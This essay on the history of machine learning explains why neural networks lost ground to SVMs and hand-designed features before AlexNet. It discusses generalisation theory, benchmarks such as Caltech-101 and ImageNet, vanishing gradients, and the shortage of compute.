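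Their paper was largely an attempt to answer this complaint, and Platt lent it credibility because he had also invented one of the main ways to train SVMs. They wrote that research had slowed because people thought training required "arcane black magic". Their own network left out most of the special techniques then in use. They found that it needed at least 5 features in the first layer and 50 in the second, but that larger numbers made no difference. They suspected that some of the old tricks had been needed only because computers were slow. Their computer was about 30 times faster than those used for the 1998 results, so they could make hundreds of passes through the training data.

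The tuning that neural networks required was a good reason for someone with a deadline in 1997 to prefer an SVM. It was a much weaker reason for the field to stop working on networks, because making a method easier to use is a normal research problem, and three people at Microsoft made good progress on this one.

A neural network's results also depend on its random starting weights, which is inconvenient and makes published results harder to check. But a researcher can train the network several times and report the average and the spread. The variation matters only if it is large compared with the differences between methods.

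### The generalisation bound

A more mathematical objection was that networks had too many weights. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, put it in statistical terms. Suppose one trains the same kind of model on many different samples of data. The expected squared error on new examples is then

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much predictions vary from one training sample to the next. A small network has high bias because it can't represent the right answer. A large one has low bias, but it can fit the random quirks of each sample, which raises the variance. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992) illustrated these ideas with experiments on artificial data and handwritten numerals, and suggested that the feedforward networks of the day were largely inadequate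 for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning.

Statistical learning theory, which Vapnik had helped to found, turned the worry about size into a formula. It measures the capacity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension h (after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane, if they aren't in a row, in all eight ways. No set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of lines in a plane is 3. If m is the number of training examples, then in a standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − η,

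true error ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/η)] / m )

LeNet-5 had 60,000 adjustable weights and 60,000 training images. A network's VC dimension is often larger than its number of weights, but setting h to 60,000 gives a rough idea. With h = m, the first part of the fraction is ln 2 + 1, or 1.693. For 95 percent confidence, the second part is ln 80 / 60,000, or 0.00007, which is negligible. The square root of 1.693 is 1.30, so the formula allows the true error to be up to 130 percentage points above the training error.

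No classifier can be wrong more than 100 percent of the time, so the bound rules out nothing. LeNet-5's measured error was about 1 percent. For a network of this capacity, the formula requires about 50 million training images to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, and about 8 billion to guarantee a gap of at most 1 point.

The bound is a correct theorem, but people misused it. A guarantee that the error will be below 130 percent is not evidence that the error will be high. The bound describes the worst case, because it has to hold for every possible source of data and every classifier in the class, including those that training would never choose. Anyone with a test set could measure the actual error.

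*Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1990) measured how well networks trained on simple functions did on average. In the worst-case theory, error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. In some of the experiments the error followed 1/m, but in others it fell exponentially, so each fixed batch of extra examples cut it by the same factor. The bound therefore described some problems fairly well and was far too pessimistic about others, and people could have known this five years before researchers began to turn away from neural networks.

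Researchers also applied a double standard by counting coefficients against neural networks but not against SVMs. An SVM with the fifth-power kernel draws a flat boundary in a space with about 87 billion dimensions, and by a simple count of coefficients it should overfit far worse than LeNet-5. Its defenders answered, with good reason, that a wide margin restricts the choice of boundary however many dimensions there are. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, had argued for choosing a classifier by its capacity as well as its training error, and the margin gave SVMs a way to do this without counting coefficients. Once researchers accepted that the number of coefficients didn't determine how much an SVM would overfit, they had little reason to assume that it did for networks.

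### Why large networks did not overfit

*Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (Breiman, 1995) lists "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" as an important unanswered question. Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped invent decision-tree methods, was sceptical of neural networks. He describes a network at the Mayo Clinic that was 95 percent accurate on images of healthy and diseased bones, and adds that a crude run of his own tree method got 96 percent. His scepticism makes his question better evidence than a similar remark from LeCun would have been. He had read many of the field's papers, took it as a fact that large networks often didn't overfit, and thought that theory had to explain it. He also thought the field would be better off with far fewer theorems.

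Peter Bartlett supplied part of an explanation in 1996. He proved that if training finds a network with small weights and a small error, the error on new data depends on the size of the weights and not on their number. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights going into each unit add up to at most A. For a network with two layers of weights and n inputs, the gap between the true error and a somewhat strict measure of training error then shrinks roughly like

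A³ √(ln n / m)

The number of units doesn't appear in this expression. For MNIST, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 images, the square root is about 0.01. If A is 2, the gap is about 8 percentage points, ignoring constants and some further logarithms. If A is 10, it is more than 1,000 points, which is even less useful than the VC bound. So Bartlett's theorem gave no practical guarantee for most real networks, but it removed the theoretical argument that a network with more weights must do worse. Training usually starts from small weights and often stops early, so the weights could plausibly stay small.

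Experiments supported the same conclusion. Around 2000, researchers fitted curves to a small set of noisy points. A high-order polynomial went through the training points but swung wildly between them, while a network with seven times as many weights as points did not significantly overfit.

Researchers have since partly explained why large networks can do well on new data. In the 2010s, they trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorised them perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on new images. Their capacity was the same in both cases, so capacity alone can't explain the difference, and an explanation must also involve the data and the training procedure. Other researchers found that as a model grows, its test error can first fall, then rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then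 fall again. This pattern is now called double descent, and the textbooks of the 1990s covered only the first fall and the rise.

Researchers can also partly explain why the error falls again. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to find relatively simple ones. Mathematicians have proved that when a flat boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the usual loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which an SVM computes directly. The results for networks of practical size are much less complete. As of 2026, researchers still have no generally accepted theory for accurately predicting test error from a network and a dataset without training anything.

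### The bet between Jackel and Vapnik

Hinton ends his lecture with the written bet that Jackel and Vapnik made in 1995. It had two parts:

1. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding, with conditions and bounds, of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would win anyway if he was the one who worked it out.
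2. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of this kind any more.

Each man lost the part of the bet he had proposed. Jackel lost his because nobody had such a theory by 2000, and so much of it is still missing that he might lose even today. Vapnik lost his because banks were still using such networks to read cheques in 2005.

In the first part, both men took it for granted that big networks worked well on large datasets, but they disagreed about whether anyone would explain why. Vapnik may have expected engineers to drop a method without a theory once they had one with a theory, and he was nearly right about machine learning researchers. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun blames this attitude for the field's abandoning neural networks for over ten years, and compares it to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you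 dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun is not a neutral source, and he overstates the case when he writes that researchers ignored methods that worked better, since the digit results were close to a tie. Hinton's distinction between two kinds of problem is more useful. Statisticians usually study problems with fewer than a hundred measurements per example, a lot of noise, and a fairly simple pattern. The difficulty is to avoid mistaking noise for structure, and Hinton agrees that an SVM is a sensible choice there. Images and speech have many more measurements and structure too complicated for a simple model, while noise is less of a problem. They are difficult because they require a good representation, which an SVM can't learn because its features are fixed.

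Most of the objections were reasonable for the first kind of problem. Researchers were wrong to apply them to the second kind, where convolutional networks were already doing well. Hinton thinks small computers and small datasets held the networks back, and that theory had little to do with it.

### Reviewing, funding and a company split

Some of the retreat had nothing to do with the merits of neural networks. LeCun stopped working on them around 1996. AT&T split up that year, and the engineers who built the cheque readers went to a new company, Lucent, while LeCun's research group stayed at AT&T. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, which made banking machines. In an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun says that nobody at NCR had any idea what a convolutional network was. He spent about five years on compressing scanned documents and returned to neural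 networks in 2002, the same year SVMs took the digit record. It is hard to know how much further neural networks would have got if the group had stayed together, but the comparison between the two methods was less fair in those years than it had been at Bell Labs.

Money was also scarce. Cardon and colleagues write that institutional support became very rare between 1995 and 2007. They overstate the case in calling the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) the only backer of the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, since all three had salaried jobs and Microsoft was paying for similar work. But CIFAR paid for a community, which the others didn't. Hinton started a CIFAR programme on neural computation and perception in the early 2000s. In 2007 NIPS turned down the group's proposal for an official workshop, so they held an unofficial one with CIFAR's money, and according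 to LeCun hundreds of people came.

This mattered partly because conferences draw their reviewers from the field, so when most researchers leave a direction, the remaining papers on it go mostly to reviewers who don't know it. As an invented example, suppose each paper gets three reviewers at random. If 5 percent of reviewers understand neural networks, only 14 percent of the papers on them will get even one such reviewer. If 20 percent do, about half the papers will. LeCun dates the change at the machine learning conferences to 2007 or 2008, when submissions began to reach reviewers interested in neural networks.

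Computer vision researchers took longer to accept neural networks. LeCun and his colleagues submitted a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image by object type to the 2012 edition of CVPR, the main vision conference. By LeCun's account, it matched or beat the best accuracy of the time and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative, and he recalls comments asking why anyone would learn features that they could build in by hand. His memory of his own rejection may not be impartial, and reviewers are right to be suspicious of a surprising result, but these reviewers could have asked for the code or another test. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest later that year.

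## Small image benchmarks and the making of ImageNet

Vision researchers who rejected neural networks in the 2000s had evidence for doing so. On Caltech-101, one of their standard benchmarks, convolutional networks did far worse than SVMs with hand-designed features. But researchers usually trained on only 15 or 30 pictures of each kind of object, and neural networks do badly with so few.

### The benchmarks of the 2000s

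Researchers often tested general-purpose learning methods on datasets from the UCI repository, which the University of California, Irvine, has kept since 1987. Its best-known datasets are small tables. Iris has 150 flowers with four measurements each, Wine has 178 wines, and the Pima diabetes table has 768 patients. A network has little to discover in a table like Iris because a botanist had already chosen which features to measure.

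Fei-Fei Li built Caltech-101 during her PhD by checking image search results by hand over a few months. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest from 2005 to 2012, used harder photographs, often with several objects in one scene, but had only 20 categories. Most of the image dataset sizes below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

| Dataset | Total examples | Categories | Usual training examples per category |
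|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (UCI) | 150 | 3 | under 50 |
| Caltech-101 | about 9,000 | 101 | 15 to 30 |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | a few hundred |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| ImageNet contest, 2010 | 1,461,406 | 1,000 | about 1,200 |

The pictures within each Caltech-101 category were also rather alike. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) averaged the pictures in several categories from both datasets and measured the file size of each average. If the animals stand in different places and poses, the average is a grey blur, which compresses to a small file. The Caltech-101 averages made larger files than the ImageNet ones, so the Caltech-101 pictures of pandas and elephants varied less.

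### Why small datasets favour hand-designed features

A typical vision system of the time did very little learning. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, describe a basic version:

1. The program cuts the image into overlapping patches of 20 × 20 pixels.
2. It describes each patch with SIFT, a hand-designed feature that records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions.
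3. It replaces each description with the most similar of 1,000 standard ones, called visual words, which a clustering program has chosen from 10 million patches.
4. It counts how often each visual word occurs, and a linear SVM classifies the image from the 1,000 counts.

The SVM learns only about 1,000 weights per category. AlexNet has 60 million weights, or about 20,000 for each of the 3,030 training images in Caltech-101 when 30 are used per category. The hand-designed system has low variance because it has so few weights to fit, but its bias stays high however much data it gets, because SIFT discards some of the information in the image. A network that learns its features has low bias but high variance.

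So a larger dataset can change which method has the lower error. In an invented example with n training images per category, the test error in percent is 25 + 60/√n with hand-designed features and 5 + 300/√n with learned ones.

| Images per category (invented example) | Error, hand-designed features | Error, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40% | 80% |
| 36 | 35% | 55% |
| 144 | 30% | 30% |
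| 900 | 27% | 15% |

If every benchmark stopped at 36 images per category, hand-designed features would win every comparison by a wide margin. Researchers would read those results correctly but still be wrong about which method would do better with more data.

The best evidence that something like this happened on Caltech-101 came a year after AlexNet. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a slightly modified AlexNet from scratch on Caltech-101. It classified 22.8 percent of the test images correctly with 15 training images per category, and 46.5 percent with 30. The best rival methods got 73.2 and 84.3 percent. Zeiler and Fergus then trained the same network on 1.3 million ImageNet images, after removing the 44 images that appeared in both datasets so that it could not have memorised the test images. When they froze its features and retrained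 only the last layer on Caltech-101, it got 83.8 percent with 15 images per category and 86.5 percent with 30.

On Caltech-256, a larger successor, the pretrained network beat the best competing method with only 6 training images per category against 60. On PASCAL it lost, scoring 79.0 percent against 82.2. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this is because PASCAL's photographs show whole scenes, while their network could give only one label per picture. The experiment does not fully trace the two curves, because the extra training images came from a different collection and the competing methods were not trained on them.

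A careful reader couldn't have predicted the reversal from the small benchmark alone, because it gives only two points on each curve. Going from 15 to 30 images cut the error of the network trained from scratch by 24 percentage points and the best rival's by only 11, which suggests that the network would eventually overtake the rival. Relative to their starting levels, though, the network's error fell by 31 percent and the rival's by 41 percent, which suggests that the rival would stay ahead.

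Some of the networks' trouble on Caltech-101 came from their design. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) tested much smaller networks with 30 images per category. A network in the older style got 29.7 percent. Adding a step that takes the absolute value of each filter's output doubled accuracy to 59.5 percent, and adding another that evens out the contrast raised it to 64.7 percent. A better design closed much of the gap without more data, but the result was still well below the best hand-designed systems.

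The same experiments included a network whose filters stayed at their random starting values, so that only the final classifier learned. It scored 62.9 percent, less than 2 points below the network with trained filters. Learning the features hardly helped on this benchmark, and a researcher could reasonably have concluded that it was not worth the effort.

### How Li's group built ImageNet

According to Understanding AI, Li had learned from Caltech-101 that vision algorithms, including her own, tended to do better when trained on larger and more varied image sets. After she arrived at Princeton in January 2007, she became obsessed with an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, about 300 times as many as in Caltech-101.

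Fei-Fei Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a German shepherd is a dog and a dog is a mammal. She dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories. A program then sent each category's synonyms to several search engines, in English and four other languages, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about one in ten search results showed the right object, so people had to check them.

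The plan to use undergraduates was impractical because it required too much labour. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give one version of the calculation, with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each and three people to check every picture. That makes 1.2 billion judgements, which would take one person 19 years at two per second, working around the clock. A hundred people could have finished much sooner, but they would still have had to be paid for 167,000 hours of work. At $10 an hour, a wage assumed here for illustration, that comes to $1.7 million.

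The group then considered letting software do part of the labelling but decided against it. Li and Deng explain that machine-made datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time". A 2007 classifier choosing the pictures would have tended to keep those it could already recognise, so a much better method would have had little chance to stand out.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, made human checking affordable, and about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Some workers were careless and some categories were hard, so the group varied the number of votes by category. At least ten workers voted on a sample of pictures from each category, and software used these votes to estimate how reliable a given level of agreement was. If two workers voted and both said yes, a picture was 97 percent likely to show a cat but only 83 percent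 likely to show a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. In a later check of 80 categories, 99.7 percent of the labels were right.

The mentor who advised Li to grow with her field also told her that she had "taken this idea way too far", and Li later told VentureBeat that "hardly anybody supported" ImageNet. The project nearly used up her laboratory's money. In 2009 the main vision conference accepted the paper describing the first 3.2 million images, but as a poster instead of a talk. The collection eventually reached 14 million images.

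### The contests of 2010 and 2011

Li's group turned ImageNet into a yearly contest to attract attention. Berg, Li and Deng (2010) set out the rules in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*. Entrants trained their systems on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then tested them on 150,000 new images, with five guesses allowed per image. More than 150 people or groups registered, and 11 teams submitted entries. A team from the electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois won with hand-designed features and an SVM, missing the right label on 28.2 percent of the test images. Xerox's European laboratory came second with 33.6 percent.

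Participation in the classification contest collapsed to four teams in 2011. Xerox won, again with SVMs, and the best error fell to 25.8 percent, a gain of 2.4 percentage points after two years of work by strong teams. Li writes in her memoir that if ImageNet was a bet, "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost".

The gain is hard to interpret because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests. There were so many test images that the standard error is only about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain the gain, but an easier set of categories might. Xerox's own error fell by almost 8 points in the same year, which looks less like stagnation.

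The 2010 results were also evidence against the worry that ImageNet was too hard for any algorithm. The entries' errors ranged from 28 to 79 percent, so the benchmark clearly separated good methods from bad ones. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the remaining 26 percent error came from the pictures or from the methods. A person could have found out by taking the test, as Andrej Karpathy, then a PhD student at Stanford, did in 2014. His error was about 5 percent. A similar trial in 2011 would have shown that a better method could still remove most of the errors.

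The next contest, in 2012, made it clearer that the methods were limiting accuracy. The best entry without a neural network had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, while AlexNet's was about 10 points lower on the same images.

### The circular problem

Benchmarks and methods can hold each other back. A large dataset is expensive, so people build one only if they expect it to help the methods they use. But a method that needs a large dataset looks bad until somebody builds one, so few people use it.

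In the invented example, going from 36 to 900 images per category lowers the error of hand-designed features from 35 to 27 percent. Someone who knew only those methods could reasonably doubt that 8 points were worth two years of a laboratory's budget. The same data would lower the error of learned features from 55 to 15 percent, but in 2007 hardly anyone in computer vision would have included them in the calculation. Li's mentor may therefore have judged the project correctly by the methods of the day.

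ImageNet broke the circle by accident. The hypothesis VentureBeat attributes to Li, that ImageNet held the key to advancing deep learning research, seems to be hindsight, since documents from the time don't mention it. Li believed in data and would have welcomed any method that used it. In the 2009 paper, ImageNet was meant to be a training resource and benchmark for vision research in general. The paper tests nearest-neighbour methods, which label a picture by finding similar ones, and a boosted classifier. None of the four methods in the 2010 study of 10,000 categories is a neural network either. In their 2017 slides, Li and Deng list the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes".

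One group of neural network supporters built a large benchmark themselves. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou photographed 50 toys from many angles and under different lighting, producing 194,400 images in five categories. On toys left out of training, convolutional networks had an error rate of about 7 percent and SVMs about 13 percent. This was good evidence, and it was available from 2004, but a sceptic could easily discount it because the images showed only 50 plain-coloured toys and the people who built the benchmark favoured neural networks. ImageNet was more persuasive partly because its makers had no stake in neural networks.

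Small benchmarks also influenced what supporters of neural networks worked on. In a 2009 lecture, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun introduced his group's results on Caltech-101 with the word "OUCH!" and said the problem was too few labelled samples. Instead of collecting more, his group looked for ways to train networks with very few, such as learning filters from unlabelled pictures first. According to the group's page at NYU, one of its systems got over 75 percent on Caltech-101, but that system used SIFT, a hand-designed method, for its low-level features, even though people in the group had argued for learned features for twenty years.

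### How the benchmark decides which method wins

The number of images per category is only one of the choices that can change a ranking. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, working in LeCun's group, tested one feature-learning method on both digits and objects. It had an error rate of 0.64 percent on MNIST, close to the best results of the time, but classified only 54 percent of Caltech-101 images correctly. Someone who saw only the MNIST result would have thought much better of the method than someone who saw only the Caltech-101 result.

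Rankings can also change with the number of categories. In their 2010 study, Deng and colleagues compared a linear SVM with a nearest-neighbour method that used the same visual words. With 200 categories, the SVM's accuracy was about 10 points higher. With more than 7,000, the nearest-neighbour method was ahead by about half a point, a relative gain of 11 to 16 percent because every method's accuracy was low by then. They suspect that the SVMs did worse because each category has its own SVM, and the right one must give a higher score than thousands of others. This effect differs from the crossing curves, since the number of images per category stayed roughly the same, but it is further evidence that results from a small benchmark may not carry over to a large one.

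The kind of category matters too. The same study found that 200 categories taken from Caltech-256 were about as easy to classify as 200 random ones, while accuracy on 134 kinds of fungus was less than a third as high. Caltech's categories are mostly very different things that can be told apart without fine detail, so a benchmark of fungi would have rewarded different features.

Researchers still argue about this over tables like those in the UCI repository, where combinations of decision trees beat neural networks for many years. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of such tables, found that the trees were still strong, but that neural networks caught up when every method got more time for tuning and could combine several trained models. A benchmark with a short time limit would therefore favour the trees. Networks pretrained on many other tables did best on the small datasets.

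Small benchmarks still helped people who already believed in neural networks to improve them. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, MNIST was still driving progress in 2012, when Hinton and his colleagues used it to introduce dropout, a way to reduce overfitting that later became standard. Jarrett and colleagues used Caltech-101 to show how much a network improves when its filters' outputs are rectified, and AlexNet used a similar step. But small benchmarks were much less useful for deciding between neural networks and other methods.

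### Speech as a test of the explanation

If the lack of a large benchmark was the main thing holding neural networks back, they should have won earlier in fields that had one. The digit results fit this explanation, since MNIST has 6,000 training images per class and networks did at least as well as SVMs there. Speech recognition is a harder test. Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations, dates from the early 1990s and contains about 300 hours of speech. Recognisers usually cut speech into 100 short frames per second, so 300 hours gives about 108 million training examples. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so they are worth much less than 108 million separate pictures, but the dataset was still large for its time, and researchers competed on it for years.

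In the 1990s, some groups used small neural networks inside their speech recognisers, but the results were only about as good as the standard method's, so other groups didn't switch. That changed around 2009, when Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's graphics chips and he was surprised by how well it worked. He told a conference of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

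In 2011 researchers at Microsoft trained a deep network on about 300 hours of speech from the Switchboard benchmark and cut the word error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The standard method needed some 2,000 hours to do as well. So for well over a decade, speech researchers had a large, respected benchmark with enough data for a deep network to win by a wide margin, but nobody had used one to do so.

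This counts against the missing benchmark as the main explanation for the 1990s. If somebody had built ImageNet in 1997, SVMs would probably have won its contests for ten years, because something else was still missing. The benchmark probably mattered more near the end. Deep networks won convincingly in speech between 2009 and 2011 and in vision in 2012, so the lack of ImageNet before 2009 may have delayed vision by one to three years. This is a rough guess from two fields, and it assumes that vision researchers would have tried deep networks as quickly as speech researchers did once they had the data and the chips.

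## How much of the delay was missing compute

The speech networks that finally won on Switchboard ran on graphics chips, which suggests that slow computers had held neural networks back more than missing benchmarks had. In his 2012 lecture, Hinton says backpropagation disappointed people in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. He also says the deep networks of the time were too small and started from badly chosen weights.

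The field was not equally to blame for each of these shortages. Graphics cards like those of 2012 were not available in 1998, whatever researchers thought of neural networks. Labelled data took money and labour to produce. Better starting weights required almost none of either, so if the lack of them was the main obstacle, more researchers working on the problem could have removed it much sooner.

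### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation multiplies the derivative of the loss by a weight and by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at each layer on its way back through the network. Many early networks used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 0.25. In a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, each layer cuts the derivative to a quarter or less, so at most 1/65,536 of it remains after eight layers. When a step changes a weight near the output by 0.1, it changes one near the input by about 0.0000015, so the early layers hardly learn. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1991 work by Sepp Hochreiter on this problem.

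In a wide layer, the random weights partly cancel, and the size of the derivative depends mostly on their spread. If every layer has n units and the starting weights have standard deviation s, each layer multiplies a typical derivative by about s√n times the slope of the activation function. With 1,000 units, a slope of 1 and s = 0.01, the factor is 0.32, and about a ten-thousandth of the derivative remains after eight layers. With s = 0.032, the factor is 1, and the derivative reaches the first layer at about full size. So improving the starting weights can be as simple as changing one number in the program.

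Rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, also help because an active unit has a slope of exactly 1, while the logistic function flattens out for large inputs. In the mid-2000s, before rectified units were common, several groups used layer-by-layer pretraining instead. They trained the first layer to find patterns in unlabelled images, trained the second on the first layer's outputs, and so on. Backpropagation then started from weights that already detected useful patterns. Most researchers later dropped the pretraining.

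These fixes didn't require 2012 hardware, but they became common only between about 2006 and 2012, roughly 15 to 20 years after Hochreiter's analysis. More researchers working on the problem could plausibly have shortened that gap.

### Rerunning a network from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the small convolutional network that LeCun's group had trained on postcode digits in 1989. The network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Karpathy couldn't find the original images, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on his laptop, so the laptop was nearly 3,000 times as fast. He then added modern techniques one after another, and separately tried a larger training set.

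| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| + modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| + optimiser that adapts each weight's step size | 7,291 | 72 |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
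| All changes, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

With the data unchanged, modern techniques cut the errors by about 60 percent. They made training nearly four times as long, or about 12 days on a 1989 computer. Patient researchers could have waited that long, so better ideas would have helped on this task even with the computers of the time.

More data alone cut the errors by about a third, but that run also used more compute. It made 100 passes over 50,000 images, which is 5 million training steps, compared with 168,000 in the original run. That would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation.

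The experiment makes the missing ideas look easier to find than they were. Karpathy knew in advance which techniques tended to work. He also checked each change on the test images, so some of the gain may be luck. He could have tried 50 variations in little more than an hour, while someone in 1989 with one workstation would have needed five months. Slow computers made good techniques harder to discover as well as to use. Karpathy eventually ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

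### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment, using old methods and far more compute. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation, one image at a time, without convolution or pretraining. They distorted the digits anew for every pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network, with five hidden layers and 12 million weights, had an error rate of 0.35 percent, the lowest anyone had published.

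Training the network took 114.5 hours on a gaming card that ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor of the day, which would have needed about six months. According to the paper, processors at the time of the early MNIST experiments were at least 20 times slower still, so the same training would have taken more than ten years then.

This network made 35 mistakes and the previous best made 39, so the record itself means little. A better comparison is with a fully connected network from 2003 with a single hidden layer of 800 units, which made 70. That gap of 35 digits is more than three standard errors, so the larger, deeper network was almost certainly better. Its training algorithm dated from the 1980s, its images from the 1990s, and the most sophisticated distortions had been available since 2003, so compute was the main thing that had been missing for this task.

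The starting weights may have helped more than the paper suggests. They were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a standard deviation s of 0.029. In the group's network with nine hidden layers of n = 1,000 units, s√n is 0.91. The steepest slope of their nonlinear function is 1.14, so each layer multiplied a typical derivative by at most about 1.04 at the start. With weights ten times smaller, less than a ten-millionth of the derivative would have remained after eight layers. Someone with the same graphics card and worse starting weights might well have decided that deep networks couldn't learn.

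### Training AlexNet in 1998

The field changed its mind about neural networks because of their results on photographs, which are larger than images of digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. It trained on two gaming graphics cards in five to six days and won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than 10 percentage points.

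OpenAI's analysis *AI and compute* (2018) estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The network performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each of which counts as two operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it, and AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The other estimate is based on the hardware. Two cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, would also perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations if they ran for 5.5 days at a third of that speed.

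*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, gives speeds suitable for estimating how long that would have taken in the 1990s. Moravec put the power available to a typical AI program at 500 million instructions a second by 1998. The latest supercomputers could do about a trillion calculations a second.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
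|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989, at the speed it trained LeCun's network | 250,000 | 64,000 years |
| AI researcher's workstation, 1998 | 500 million | 32 years |
| Largest supercomputers, late 1997 | 1 trillion | 6 days |
| AlexNet's two gaming cards | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The estimates in the two middle rows are optimistic because they count every instruction as useful arithmetic. At 17 percent of full speed, which *AI and compute* usually assumes for ordinary processors, the workstation would have needed about 190 years and the supercomputer 34 days. Hinton's figures are about right either way. The two cards were about 2,000 times as fast as the 1998 workstation, and ImageNet's training set was 20 times the size of MNIST's and 165 times the size of the 1989 one.

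So a computer that could train AlexNet existed by the end of 1997, but neural network researchers had no chance of getting it. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate a human when there were millions of humans already. Physicists needed such machines for simulations that cheaper computers couldn't run. He added in a later exchange that most supercomputers were designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes, and that even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones. Chess was an exception because computer companies wanted the publicity.

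A single run would not have been absurdly expensive. If a $20 million machine lasts five years, six days of its time cost about $60,000, and 34 days cost about $370,000. But nobody gets a network like AlexNet right the first time. A hundred full-size trial runs would have cost between $6 million and $37 million, not counting the cost of labeling a million photographs. A funder who already knew the network would work might have paid that much, but nobody could have justified it in 1998 from results on digits.

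A hundred ordinary workstations could in principle have finished in four months, and pooling them looks cheaper, but they would have had to keep exchanging weights or derivatives while they trained. Cireşan and colleagues still considered that hard in 2010 because communication between computers was slow. Moravec had a similar experience in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways to run his robot program on 4,096 of the Connection Machine's simple processors. He never got more than about 40 million useful instructions a second, compared with 20 million on his desktop workstation.

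If computing power sets the pace of AI research, fewer researchers with bigger machines might be better. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked Moravec whether he would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that moving the equipment from 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining 1 percent would have given those sites 100 times the power, but that this was only about a seven-year lead because speeds were doubling every year. He expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. He also doubted that a handful of people could do enough trial and error, and Karpathy's table shows how much trial and error can contribute.

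### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's terms, neural networks had lost the hardware lottery. An idea wins this lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Supporters had said since the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel hardware. Several groups built special chips for them, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving the designs. Ordinary processors also got faster so quickly that they soon caught up with the special chips. The games industry later paid for the development of a parallel chip, the GPU, to render graphics.

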